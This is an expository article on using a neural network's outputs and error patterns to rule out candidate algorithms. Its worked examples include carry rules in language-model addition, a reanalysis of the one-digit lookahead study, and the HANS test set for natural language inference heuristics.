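# Using output behaviour to rule out candidate algorithms in neural networks

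## How outputs bear on the algorithm inside a network

A neural network is a program built from many simple arithmetic units joined by numerical weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are right on a large set of examples, so no programmer writes the steps that produce those outputs. A language model, which is a network trained to predict the next piece of a text, may therefore multiply two numbers correctly without its developers knowing which algorithm it uses. Researchers can look for the algorithm through internal analysis, which is the study of the network's weights and its activations, the numbers its units pass on when they process a particular input. They can also choose inputs carefully and study only the outputs.

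Outputs alone seldom identify the procedure a network follows, but they can rule out particular procedures, often with little effort. Psychologists have studied human minds under the same restriction for decades, and Ku, Campbell and colleagues argue in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) that many of psychologists' methods carry over to networks.

### Function, algorithm and implementation

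Multiplication is a convenient example. The function is the pairing of every two numbers with their product: 47 and 36 go with 1,692. It leaves open how anyone gets from the one to the other. A stored table is one algorithm for it, with an entry for each pair and a step that looks the entry up. The two-digit numbers alone need 8,100 entries, and three-digit numbers times four-digit numbers need 8.1 million. Long multiplication is a different algorithm for the same function. It needs only the products of single digits and a rule for carrying, which *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) gives in the following form. Count columns from the right, starting at 0. Let aᵢ and bⱼ be the digits of the two numbers, cₖ the digits of the product, and rₖ the carry out of column k, with no carry into column 0:

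- sₖ = the sum of aᵢ × bⱼ over all i + j = k
- cₖ = (sₖ + rₖ₋₁) mod 10
- rₖ = (sₖ + rₖ₋₁) / 10, rounded down

For 47 × 36, the units column gives 7 × 6 = 42, so the procedure writes 2 and carries 4. The tens column gives 7 × 3 + 4 × 6 = 45, which the carry raises to 49, so the procedure writes 9 and carries 4. The hundreds column gives 4 × 3 = 12, which the carry raises to 16, and the result is 1,692.

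The implementation is the set of network parts that carry out the algorithm. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) examines a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, trained on products of four-digit numbers. That network represents the carry into each column as an angle, with the activations for different carries lying around a ring. Another network could represent the carry differently and still do long multiplication. Similarly, Ned Block (1995), in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, describes two versions of an AND gate, which gives a 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. One is made of electrical switches. In the other, a cat strains at its leash hard enough to open a door only when it sees two mice, yet both gates compute the same thing. The division into function, algorithm and implementation follows the neuroscientist David Marr,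 who proposed three such levels in 1982. Output tests are used to investigate the algorithm, the middle level.

Block also describes two multiplying machines that accept and return decimal numbers. One works in decimal throughout, while the other converts to binary, multiplies, and converts back. When both work perfectly, they give the same answer for every input, so comparing answers cannot distinguish them. Faults would distinguish them, because a carry lost in the decimal machine lowers the answer by a multiple of ten, such as 40, while a carry lost in a binary addition lowers it by a power of two, such as 64. Evidence about an algorithm therefore comes mostly from errors in computing the function, or from something observable besides the answer, such as the time taken.

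### Candidates and their signatures

A candidate algorithm is a fully specified procedure that the network might be running on a given task. The equations above qualify, but "the model reasons about arithmetic" does not, because it predicts no particular answer to any problem. The equations also form a causal model, which is a candidate written as variables and the functions linking them, so that it predicts the effects of changing one variable. For example, changing the carry out of the units column of 47 × 36 from 4 to 3 changes the equations' answer from 1,692 to 1,682.

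A behavioural signature is a pattern in outputs that one candidate algorithm predicts and at least one rival does not. Suppose a network does long multiplication but sometimes makes a carry one too small. It will sometimes err on 47 × 36 but never on 12 × 13, where no column reaches ten. A network that looks up answers in a stored table would not show this pattern if the damaged entries were unrelated to carries. But a table learned from text might also fail more often on problems with carries, because small numbers produce fewer carries and appear more often in text, so the table would be most complete for them. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) found in *Close enough?* that accuracy on multiplication fell as the number of carries rose, at every problem size with enough carry-free cases to judge, but this result alone is consistent with either algorithm.

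Some candidate algorithms are heuristics, rules that give the right answer on many inputs but fail on an identifiable class of others. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) study questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. They count a cue as heuristic if a rule based on that cue alone gives a wrong answer somewhere in the full range of inputs. For example, the rule "the larger numeral wins" is right about 110 cm and 1.2 cm but wrong about 110 cm and 1.2 m.

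### The logic of elimination

Ku and colleagues found that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but 17% of the time when it was 29. One candidate algorithm is plain counting, in which the model goes through the list, adds one for each letter, and outputs the total. If it has a chance p of slipping at each letter, its accuracy on a list of n letters is (1 − p)ⁿ. Accuracy of 97% at 30 letters implies a p of about 0.1%, which predicts 97.1% at 29 letters. No value of p comes close to both observed accuracies, so the results rule out this candidate.

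The result rules out the candidate only in combination with the calculation's assumptions, which were that errors are spread evenly over the letters, that the network reads both lists in the same way, and that the total reaches the output unchanged. The network could still count correctly and then drift towards common numbers when it produces the answer, or it could estimate the length and name a common number nearby. Ku and colleagues attribute the gap to 30 being more frequent in text than 29, which is compatible with both possibilities.

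The general form is this. If a candidate and a set of assumptions together imply a pattern, and the pattern does not appear, then the candidate or one of the assumptions is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* gives the difficulty its philosophical name, holist underdetermination: the result conflicts with something, but does not indicate with what. Two assumptions matter in nearly every study of networks:

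- **Noise.** The lapse rate is the share of answers assumed to be random slips that no candidate algorithm explains. With a lapse rate of zero, one stray error excludes every exact procedure. With a very generous one, nothing excludes anything.
- **Input reading.** Language models receive text in chunks called tokens. According to Bolton and colleagues, Llama 3 takes in a number of up to three digits as a single token, while Qwen models take in each digit separately. A candidate that works column by column presupposes that the network can get at the digits.

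*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gives a formula that predicts accuracy on addition from the length of the numbers. The formula fitted Gemini Flash and DeepSeek but failed completely for Gemini Pro. It assumes a procedure whose parameters stay the same at every length, but the paper suggests that Pro might use different algorithms for different lengths. To test this, the experimenters gave all the models a prompt that avoided the word "addition" and told them to split each number into a list of digits and follow prescribed steps. The formula then fitted Pro as well. This supports the suggestion but does not prove it, because the test shows how Pro behaves when given an algorithm, not what it did before.

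A successful prediction is weaker evidence about a candidate algorithm than a failed one. The transformer in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* made errors that were almost always off by one. A carry one unit too high or too low would produce these errors, but so would a small error in the angle at which the network represents the digit, because neighbouring digits are next to each other on the circle. Other explanations that nobody has written down may also fit. A candidate that predicts the pattern therefore survives, but how well supported it is depends on which alternatives remain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Julian Reiss's view that the warrant for a hypothesis depends on how many alternatives the evidence has eliminated and how plausible they were. Mathematical proofs set exact limits on how far such elimination can go.

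### Why accuracy separates so little

Ordinary test data consist mostly of inputs on which the serious candidates agree. When comparing lengths, for example, a network that converts both to a common unit and one that weighs crude cues will both be right if one length is far larger than the other. Sasaki and colleagues measured how strongly Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, preferred one answer to the other, and how much of the variation in that preference each account could predict. Across all metric comparisons, the true difference in size, on a logarithmic scale, predicted 69% of the variation, while a pair of yes-or-no cues (which numeral is larger, which unit is larger) predicted 82%. When the two lengths were within a factor of about 1.6 of each other, the true difference predicted 2% and the cues 76%.

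The 2% alone would be weak evidence, because the true difference hardly varies within such a narrow band and noise could hide it. The 76% is harder to attribute to noise, because noise would not follow the cues. Sasaki and colleagues still do not rule out every alternative, because their main comparison combined the cues linearly and covered only the cues they had listed.

Models with similar accuracy can also make different errors. Bolton and colleagues gave 16,991 multiplication problems to two sizes of the same model family. Qwen3.5-0.8B got 60.8% right and Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4%. When the larger model got the tens digit wrong, its digit had the same parity as the correct one 92.7% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the smaller model and about 44% by chance. These errors suggest that something in the computation differs, although differences in training could also explain them.

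### Why outputs come before internals

Internal analysis takes substantial resources, which is why many studies that use it work with small or artificial models, as Eberle, McGee and colleagues (2025) observe in *Position: We Need An Algorithmic Understanding of Generative AI*. Outsiders cannot analyse the internals of commercial models whose weights are private.

A subtler problem is that researchers tend to look inside a network for the algorithm they already have in mind. Some interpretability researchers prefer to examine circuits without a prior hypothesis, but Eberle and colleagues doubt that anyone can read such data with an "innocent eye" and recommend stating the candidate algorithms first. Their case study shows how much the result then depends on which algorithms are listed. They gave two Llama-3.1 models a description of connected rooms and asked whether a path led from one room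 to another. The candidates were breadth-first search, which checks every room one step away before going further, and depth-first search, which follows one path to its end before trying the next. Treating each layer of the network as one step, they took the two rooms with the most similar activations in each layer and compared the sequence with every possible run of each search. In the smaller model, an average of 18% of steps matched breadth-first search in order, and 24% matched depth-first search.

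Neither search fits well. But the comparison assumed that one layer corresponds to one step, so a search spread over the layers in some other way would also have fit poorly. Output tests don't need that assumption. They require only prompts, and they can rule out a search procedure before anyone has to decide what a search step would look like in a layer. This is a reason to run them first, but not to stop there. Block imagines someone who has to work out the program of a computer of alien design, and remarks that only a fool would decline to open it up.

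### Signature testing

The most general statement of the method comes from comparative psychology, which compares the minds of humans and other animals. A crow that solves a puzzle may understand what causes what, or may have learned by trial and error which movement brings food, and its success looks the same either way. Taylor, Bastos and colleagues (2022), in *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences*, call this the many-to-one mapping problem. They propose signature testing, which looks for the errors, limits and biases that a particular process would produce, in place of success testing, which checks whether an animal or machine can solve the problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, a signature is weakly or strongly diagnostic depending on how far it narrows the set of hypotheses, and a good hypothesis has to explain all the signatures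 as well as the successes.

Animal research also shows what goes wrong when researchers don't specify candidates. The encyclopedia quotes the complaint that researchers can construct an associative-learning explanation for any experimental result after the fact. "It uses heuristics" can be used the same way to explain results from language models. Researchers can avoid this problem by committing to predictions beforehand. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* asks designers of AI benchmarks to specify which signatures should appear under controlled changes, such as greater difficulty or fewer resources. *Unlimited Associative Learning as a Null Hypothesis* adds that researchers should stop treating one simple explanation as the default and should consider more hypotheses.

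Razavi criticises the proposal in *Old ideas, new twist*, arguing that some earlier studies already narrowed the hypotheses in this way and doubting that signature testing can overcome the stronger form of the many-to-one problem. The first objection concerns only the proposal's novelty. The second holds for networks too, because no number of trials can separate two candidates that share all their errors. An experimenter can measure the pattern of errors more precisely in a network than in an animal, since a network can be given thousands of independent trials, whereas an animal completes far fewer and learns from them.

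### What there is to observe

The simplest observation is whether the network's answer to each input is right or wrong. The wrong answers themselves give more information. For 47 × 36, an output of 1,682 suggests a carrying error, while 83 suggests that the network added the two numbers.

Before a network produces an answer, it gives every possible output a raw score, or logit, and a fixed formula turns these scores into probabilities. These probabilities are available for open models and sometimes for closed ones, and they can reveal a preference that the final answer does not show. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) notes that accuracy curves show where models break down but do not identify the procedure they use. Its experiments therefore compare the probabilities that a model assigns to short descriptions of different ways of multiplying. This measures a preference among descriptions,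 and a network could favour the description of a method it does not use.

The length of written reasoning is the nearest equivalent of reaction time. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a procedure that works digit by digit should need more steps for longer numbers, while a lookup table should not. Length is useful partly because the content of the reasoning can be unrelated to how the model reached its answer, as Eberle and colleagues warn. Average length can mislead, just as average accuracy can. In *Distributional signatures of computation*, Van Valkenhoef, Schuman and colleagues (2026) timed a person and three computer models searching for a small pixel face in images of 400 to nearly 320,000 pixels. Average search time rose roughly in proportion to image size in all four, but the spread of times differed. Only one model came close to the person's mixture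 of many short searches and a long tail of slow ones. None of these systems was a language model, so applying the lesson to reasoning length is an extrapolation.

In practice the work runs in this order:

1. Write each candidate as a procedure exact enough to yield an answer, right or wrong, for any input in the task.
2. State the assumptions: how the network receives the input, what lapse rate to allow, and whether one procedure covers the whole range of inputs.
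3. Find discriminating inputs, on which two candidates predict different outputs.
4. Decide, before running the network, which results would put each candidate out.
5. Run the network and record the answers, the wrong answers, the probabilities where the model gives access to them, and the length of any written reasoning.
6. Where a prediction fails, check the assumptions behind it, and drop the candidate if they hold.
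7. Take the survivors to internal analysis as causal models, whose variables an experimenter can look for in the activations and test by interchange interventions, which replace some activations with those from another input.

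## Writing a candidate algorithm so that it predicts specific mistakes

*Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?* (2025) concludes that current language models do elementary addition by pattern matching and have not learned a robust rule. That may be true, but "pattern matching" is too vague to be a candidate algorithm. One that output tests can exclude has to state:

- its input domain, meaning which problems it covers and in what form the network receives them
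- its steps, in enough detail for a person to carry them out on paper
- where it breaks, meaning the inputs on which its answers are wrong or uncertain
- what it outputs when it breaks
- a lapse rate

The domain matters because a rule that is always right on one range of inputs can fail on another. When two two-digit numbers are added, the hundreds digit of the sum can only come from a carry. A rule that writes 1 there whenever a carry arrives is always right for these sums, but it fails once the numbers being added have hundreds digits of their own. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) reports signs of this rule in very small transformers, which got 0%, 0% and 0.7% of three kinds of three-digit sums right. A network that could not handle longer numbers at all would score the same. However, training examples aimed at the misread hundreds place raised the scores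 to between 2.5% and 4.5%, while the same amount of other data hardly changed them, which is modest evidence for the rule.

A candidate algorithm needs to state the wrong output it predicts, because two candidates can fail on the same input and give different wrong answers. For example, the correct answer to 147 + 255 is 402. A procedure that loses only the carry into the hundreds gives 302, and one that ignores every carry gives 392.

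Researchers should estimate the lapse rate from inputs on which the candidate makes no mistakes. If they fit it to the hard inputs instead, the lapse rate will account for the errors that the candidate was meant to explain.

### Dull rivals

A list of candidates should include some that involve little or no arithmetic, such as a stored table of answers. The table's specification has to cover missing problems, perhaps by returning the answer to the stored problem that shares the most digits. A model that uses such a table should make more errors on problems that are rarer in the training text. If a model fails on 246 + 155 much more often than on 252 + 163, memorisation doesn't obviously explain the difference, because the two problems are probably about equally common.

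Another mundane alternative is that the model is biased toward common outputs, which may also explain GPT-4's letter counts. For 256 + 142 = 398, this candidate predicts 400, while one that mistakenly carries into the hundreds predicts 498.

### What the architecture excludes in advance

Some candidates can be ruled out before any test because they need more sequential steps than the network can do in one pass. *Cascade-free sequences, dispersion index, and state avoidance for stateful digit-wise operations* (2026) describes column addition as inherently sequential, since each column needs its incoming carry to determine its outgoing carry. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, L, and each layer can use only what the layers below it have produced. If a layer can do at most s dependent steps, the network can do at most s × L in one pass.

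*The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies Qwen3-4B, an open model with 36 layers. Suppose each layer settles one carry. If a carry runs from the last column to the first in a sum of two 100-digit numbers, the schoolbook procedure needs about a hundred steps to reach the first digit, so it cannot produce that digit in one pass.

This rules out one procedure, but the model may still compute the function another way. Another exact procedure works on all the columns at once. To find the carry into a column, it looks to the right for the nearest column whose digits do not sum to 9 and checks whether they sum to 10 or more. This takes only a few steps, however long the numbers are. Bie, Dick and colleagues note in *AI-rithmetic* (2026) that modern architectures can in principle do basic arithmetic exactly. The bound also applies only to a single pass. A model that writes out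 intermediate steps makes a new pass for every token, so it can carry out a longer chain of steps.

Storage also limits what a network can memorize. A network with billions of weights might conceivably store the sums of all 640,000 ordered pairs of numbers between 100 and 899. Wen and colleagues used sums of three ten-digit numbers, and there are more than 10²⁹ combinations of those, so a network could not store a complete table.

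For three-digit sums, neither limit excludes much. Finding the first digit of 147 + 255 requires at most two carries, and a model with dozens of layers has enough depth to compute them, so insufficient depth would not explain a wrong answer.

### The one-digit lookahead rule

Language models write numbers from left to right, but carries travel from right to left. A model that produces one digit per token must write the first digit of a sum before any of the others. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that models handle this by using only the next column to predict the carry.

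When two numbers are added, a column's digits usually determine whether it produces a carry. It never does if they sum to 8 or less, and always does if they sum to 10 or more. If they sum to 9, the column produces a carry only if it receives one. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026), which studies models that can fill in the digits of an answer in any order, adds that the carry can also be determined locally if the column's correct answer digit is already visible. A model that writes from left to right never has that digit when it needs the carry.

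Let tᵢ be the sum of the digits in column i and rᵢ the carry out of it, with columns counted from the right starting at 0. The exact procedure and the one-digit rule then differ as follows:

- Exact: rᵢ = (tᵢ + rᵢ₋₁) / 10, rounded down.
- One-digit rule: compute tᵢ / 10 and (tᵢ + m) / 10, round both down, and choose one of the two results with equal probability.

Here m is the largest carry that could arrive from the right. For n operands, Baeumel and colleagues set it to 9n / 10, rounded down, which gives 1 for two operands and 3 for four.

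For 147 + 293, the tens digits sum to 13. The two options are 13 / 10 and 14 / 10, which both round down to 1. The rule therefore carries 1, and the hundreds column gives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, the correct first digit of 440.

For 147 + 255, the tens column sums to 9 without a carry from the ones column and 10 with one. Dividing by 10 and rounding down gives a carry of 0 or 1 into the hundreds column. The rule picks one at random, so it writes the hundreds digit as 3 or 4 with equal probability, and the correct digit is 4.

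This candidate is well specified in most respects. It covers any sum that a model writes digit by digit, fails on identifiable inputs, and gives the probability of each output on those inputs. However, it has no lapse rate, and Baeumel and colleagues treat its accuracy as an upper limit on the models' accuracy.

The rule came from probes, small classifiers that read a quantity from a network's activations. Baeumel and colleagues trained them on activations from just before a model writes the first digit. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, two open models that write one digit per token, the probes recovered the units digit of the answer less than 24% of the time at every layer, and the tens digit notably more often. This suggested that the models ignore the units column, which the researchers then tested using the models' outputs. The probe results don't fully support this inference, because the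 probes were trained to recover a digit and the rule concerns a carry. A final digit of 2 can come from a units column that sums to 2 or 12, so a network could represent the carry without representing the digit.

### Five kinds of carry

Baeumel and colleagues tested the rule on five sets of 100 three-digit sums. In three sets, the tens digits settle the carry into the hundreds, and in the other two they sum to 9, so the carry depends on the ones digits. The table gives percentage accuracy on the hundreds digit. It includes two Gemma-2 models from the later version of their paper and two variants of the rule. When the tens digits don't settle the carry, one variant picks at random and the other assumes no carry.

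| Set | Example | Coin flip | No carry if unsure | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| Carry from units to tens only | 236 + 125 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 96 | 99 |
| Tens sum to 9, carry passes through | 246 + 155 | 50 | 0 | 77 | 81 | 68 | 94 |
| Carry from tens to hundreds | 252 + 163 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
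| Tens sum to 9, no carry | 256 + 142 | 50 | 100 | 71 | 86 | 75 | 80 |

The models do worst on the two sets where the rule predicts errors. Memorisation would not produce this pattern unless sums with 9 in the tens column were rarer in text. A general weakness with carries would not produce it either, because the fifth set contains no carries.

However, the drop is smaller than a coin-flipping rule predicts. The rule should get about 50 of 100 problems right on each of the two hard sets, give or take 10, and all four models did better than that on both. The variant that assumes no carry fits the results even less well, because it predicts complete failure on the third set and complete success on the fifth.

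Baeumel and colleagues suggest that Gemma-2-9B tends to add the carry when unsure, which would account for its 94%, but no such bias can explain both of the model's accuracies. If a rule uses only the hundreds and tens columns, and adds a carry with probability q when the tens digits sum to 9, it will be right with probability q when there is a carry and 1 − q when there isn't. Its two accuracies therefore add up to 100%, and any other mistakes can only lower that total. The observed totals are 148% for Mistral-7B, 167% for Gemma-7B, 143% for Gemma-2-2B and 174% for Gemma-2-9B. Sampling error on the totals is about 12 points either way, far too small to explain the excess.

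The calculation assumes that the two sets contain similar hundreds and tens digits, since otherwise q could differ between them. If that assumption holds, the outputs rule out strict one-digit lookahead for all four models. Some information from the units column must affect the first digit each model outputs, even if it does so unreliably.

The wrong answers also deviate from the rule. If a model misses the carry in 246 + 155 = 401 but handles the other columns correctly, it should write 301. Baeumel and colleagues report answers like 391. For 256 + 142 = 398, a mistaken carry should give 498, but they report 400. They explain these answers as the model's later digits compensating for a wrong first digit. A rough estimate of the whole sum, or a preference for round numbers, would also produce 400. Baeumel and colleagues give no counts of these answers, so it is hard to say how strong this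 evidence is.

### Checking the predicted accuracy

Baeumel and colleagues also use the rule to predict overall accuracy. The tens digits of two operands can sum to any of 19 values, from 0 to 18. The rule is always right for 18 of them and right half the time for the remaining one, which gives (18 + 0.5) / 19 = 97.4%. They say this almost exactly matches the models' accuracy. On 5,000 sums, Gemma-7B got the first digit right 97.1% of the time, or 98.0% when the prompt included one worked example. Mistral-7B scored 94.6% and 97.5%.

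The derivation wrongly treats the 19 sums as equally likely. Of the hundred pairs of digits, only one sums to 0, but ten sum to 9. The following figures are recalculated and do not appear in the paper. With evenly distributed digits, the rule has to guess on 10% of problems and gets half of those wrong, so its predicted accuracy is 95%. Baeumel and colleagues kept the sums below 1,000, but that raises the share of guesses only to 10.1%.

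On 5,000 problems, the coin-flipping rule therefore predicts about 250 errors, give or take 30. Mistral-7B made 270 errors without a worked example, which fits the prediction. But it made only 127 with one, and Gemma-7B made 144 and 98, all far fewer than predicted. Three of the four reported accuracies are well above the corrected prediction of 95%, even though it falls within their range of 94.6% to 98.0%. The claimed match therefore disappears, and 95% is not an upper limit either.

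The original figure looked right because two departures from the derivation's assumptions nearly cancelled out. Sums of 9 are about twice as common as the derivation assumes, and the models get them wrong about half as often as a coin flip would. Weighting Mistral-7B's accuracies on the two hard sets by how often each case occurs gives an overall error rate of 2.6%, the same as the paper's prediction. But Mistral-7B's actual error rate without a worked example was 5.4%, so about half of its errors came from somewhere else, although it made none on the hundreds digit in the three easy sets. Stating a lapse rate would have revealed this discrepancy.

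### More operands and longer numbers

With more operands, carries can be larger and the rule has to guess more often. For four operands, the arriving carry can be anything from 0 to 3, so the rule has to guess whenever the tens column sums to a number ending in 7, 8 or 9. Baeumel and colleagues again count possible sums equally and predict 87.8% accuracy. If the digits are evenly distributed instead, a column's sum is equally likely to end in any digit, so the rule guesses 30% of the time and the predicted accuracy is 85%. The same argument gives 1 − (n − 1) / 20 for any number of operands n up to ten.

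The next table compares both predictions with the first version's results on the hundreds digit, without a worked example, in per cent.

| Operands | Published prediction | Even digits | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.4 | 95 | 94.6 | 97.1 |
| 3 | 92.8 | 90 | 87.8 | 85.1 |
| 4 | 87.8 | 85 | 79.2 | 83.4 |
| 5 | 82.6 | 80 | 72.3 | 80.4 |
| 6 | 77.3 | 75 | 64.3 | 66.1 |
| 8 | 66.4 | 65 | 43.6 | 15.8 |

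With three or more operands, the models mostly score below the accuracy the rule predicts, and with eight, Gemma-7B is close to the 10% that random digits would give. Baeumel and colleagues suspect that the models saw few such long sums in training. That is plausible, but it makes the decline weak evidence about lookahead, because almost any procedure that gets worse on longer sums would also score below that prediction.

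Llama-3-8B, which uses three-digit tokens, needed a separate test because its first-digit accuracy was 99% or higher on all five sets, including the two hard ones. Baeumel and colleagues gave it six-digit sums, which it has to answer in two tokens, so the last digit of the first token (the thousands digit) depends on a carry from the second. They used 100 problems of each of three kinds: no carry, a carry straight from the hundreds (111,721 + 111,435), and a carry from the tens that passes through a hundreds column summing to 9 (111,382 + 111,634). Accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply for the third kind, as the rule predicts.

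The later version repeats this test on the larger Llama-3-70B, which got the thousands digit right in 79%, 67% and 48% of problems. The model fails on 21% to 33% of problems even where the rule determines the digit, so its lapse rate is high. Allowing for these lapses, a coin flip would be right in 34% to 40% of the third set, somewhat below the observed 48%. The design omits the most useful comparison, a set in which the hundreds digits sum to 9 and no carry arrives. Without it, the two accuracies cannot be added as they can for the three-digit sums.

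### Later tests and a better candidate

When Baeumel and colleagues published the study in November 2025, they claimed that the rule sets an upper bound on performance regardless of model size. Their newer results contradict this. Gemma-2-9B wrote the correct first digit in 98.8% of two-operand sums, and in 99.2% with a worked example. Both figures are above the original and corrected limits.

In the published version, Baeumel and colleagues also experimented on the internals of Gemma-2-9B. They took 200 sums without a carry, such as 347 + 231, and replaced the activity of the units associated with the tens digit with activity from a sum that does carry, such as 347 + 482. The probability the model assigned to a hundreds digit one higher rose by 48.8 percentage points. This is good evidence that the tens column supplies information about the carry. It doesn't show that the units column supplies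 none, as the rule claims, and the outputs contradict that claim. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?*, found separate components that handle carries of different lengths, which suggests that lookahead can extend beyond one column.

Bie and colleagues tested larger and newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 10,000 sums of two numbers with up to 100 digits. They counted "close carry" errors, in which the model carries from a column that totals 9 or fails to carry from one that totals 10. These totals include any incoming carry, so the category includes errors that the one-digit rule does not predict. For example, a column whose digits sum to 8 can total 9, but the rule never errs there. About half of all close carries are in columns where the rule never errs, and the published counts do not separate these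 from the rest. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were close carries, while most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's came from misalignment (adding the numbers with one of them shifted sideways), which no carry rule predicts.

Wen and colleagues offer a candidate that fits the three-digit results better. In their account, the network estimates the total of the lower columns in units of the current column, with some random noise, and rounds down to get the carry. For the hundreds column of 147 + 255, the lower digits give 47 + 55 = 102, or 1.02. The correct carry is 1, but a little noise can push the estimate below 1, which rounds down to 0. For 147 + 293 the total is 1.40, too far from a whole number for a little noise to change the carry. On 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers, Qwen3-4B's off-by-one errors clustered where this total was close to a whole number, as the candidate predicts. Noise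 with a standard deviation of about 0.05 gave the best fit and accounted for 80% of the variation in the error rate.

This candidate also makes definite predictions for the five sets. Neither paper includes the calculation, but with the noise level kept at 0.05 and evenly distributed digits, the noisy estimate gives 69% accuracy when a carry passes through a 9, 76% when no carry arrives, and at least 97% on the other three sets. Gemma-2-2B scored 68% and 75% on the two hard sets. The close match is partly luck, since the noise level comes from a different model and much longer sums, and Mistral-7B's scores of 77% and 71% are in the opposite order. A more robust prediction is that the two accuracies can total well over 100%, because the units column contributes to the estimate.

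The two candidates also make different predictions about individual problems. The tens digits sum to 9 in both 250 + 140 and 254 + 145, so the one-digit rule chooses at random whether to carry and gets the first digit wrong half the time on each. The noisy estimate is 0.90 for the first problem and 0.99 for the second, which predicts a wrong first digit about 2% of the time on the first and 42% on the second.

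## Choosing inputs on which the candidates disagree

The one-digit lookahead rule and the noisy estimate make different predictions about 254 + 145, where the tens digits and the units digits each sum to 9. Only about ten in 1,000 random three-digit sums have this form, and about one resembles 250 + 140, which is needed to complete the comparison.

If two candidates differ on 1 input in 50, then 1,000 random inputs include only about 20 on which they disagree. If one candidate is always right and the other is wrong on those 20, their predicted accuracies are 100% and 98%, and a lapse rate of 2% can hide the difference. Looking only at the 20 inputs doesn't help much, because a network that gets 12 of them right could have a true accuracy on such inputs anywhere between 36% and 81%. With 1,000 inputs on which the candidates disagree and the same lapse rate, the predicted accuracies are 98%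 for one candidate and about 2% for the other.

### Building the set

Candidates are procedures, so an experimenter can run them on any number of inputs before involving the network:

1. Compute every candidate's output for a large pool of inputs. The pool can come from existing data, from templates, or from altered versions of familiar tasks.
2. Keep the inputs on which the outputs differ, and record what each candidate predicts.
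3. Balance the correct answers. If "no" is correct throughout, a network that always answers "no" looks perfect.
4. Control vocabulary and plausibility, so that rare words or common sense cannot produce the expected pattern.
5. Add inputs on which the candidates agree, to check that the network can do the task at all.

Computer scientists tell simple automata apart in a similar way, with input strings called distinguishing sequences.

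Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, showed language models a few statements turned into yes/no questions. "The yaks near my salamanders have amused your unicorn" contains one auxiliary verb, "have", so moving the main auxiliary to the front gives the same question as moving the first one. For "My zebras that have admired the newt haven't observed the peacocks", the first word of the output is enough to tell the two rules apart, because moving the main auxiliary, which is correct, produces a question that starts with "Haven't", while moving the first auxiliary produces one that starts with "Have".

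### HANS

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, applied this method to natural language inference. In this task, a network reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). Many networks learned the task from MNLI, a dataset with 392,702 training pairs. McCoy and colleagues suspected that these networks relied on three heuristics, each of which answers "entailment" whenever its condition holds:

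| Heuristic | Condition | Premise and hypothesis on which it fails | MNLI pairs for | MNLI pairs against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | All the hypothesis's words occur in the premise | The doctors visited the lawyer. / The lawyer visited the doctors. | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | The hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise | The judges heard the actors resigned. / The judges heard the actors. | 1,274 | 72 |
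| Constituent | The hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. / The actor slept. | 1,004 | 58 |

The heuristics are nested, because every constituent is a subsequence and every subsequence overlaps completely with the premise. Each row's counts therefore include those of the rows below it.

Ordinary test data could not expose these heuristics. Only one MNLI training pair in about 1,500 contradicts lexical overlap, so on test data with the same mix, a network could follow that heuristic strictly and lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy. The training data also did little to discourage the heuristic. In 133 of the 261 contradicting pairs, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, and a network could handle those pairs by learning a separate rule that labels them as contradictions.

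The test set, called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), contains 30,000 pairs. For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates on which it gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template. To separate the heuristics, they excluded subsequences from the lexical-overlap items and constituents from the subsequence items. They chose nouns and verbs that remain plausible together when subject and object are swapped, since a network could reject "The book read the student" without using grammar. For items that depended on a verb's grammar, they used only verbs that appeared at least 50 times in MNLI in each relevant construction.

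Four networks were trained on MNLI. DA ignores word order, ESIM reads the words in sequence, SPINN receives a grammatical tree, and BERT is a transformer pretrained on a large amount of text. The HANS columns below are percentages, averaged over the five templates on which each heuristic fails.

| Network | MNLI test | Lexical overlap fails | Subsequence fails | Constituent fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
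| DA | 72 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| BERT | 84 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

All four networks were nearly always right on items where the heuristics give the right answer. People found HANS harder than MNLI, but their errors seemed to differ from the networks' errors. Crowdworkers got 75% of the entailed items and 77% of the non-entailed items right, and three linguists averaged 97% overall.

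### Why accuracy far below chance is informative

HANS counts both "contradiction" and "neutral" as non-entailment, so each item has two possible answers and chance accuracy is 50%. A score near 50% would be hard to interpret because the network might be guessing, unable to handle the template sentences, or applying the correct rule to some items and a heuristic to the rest.

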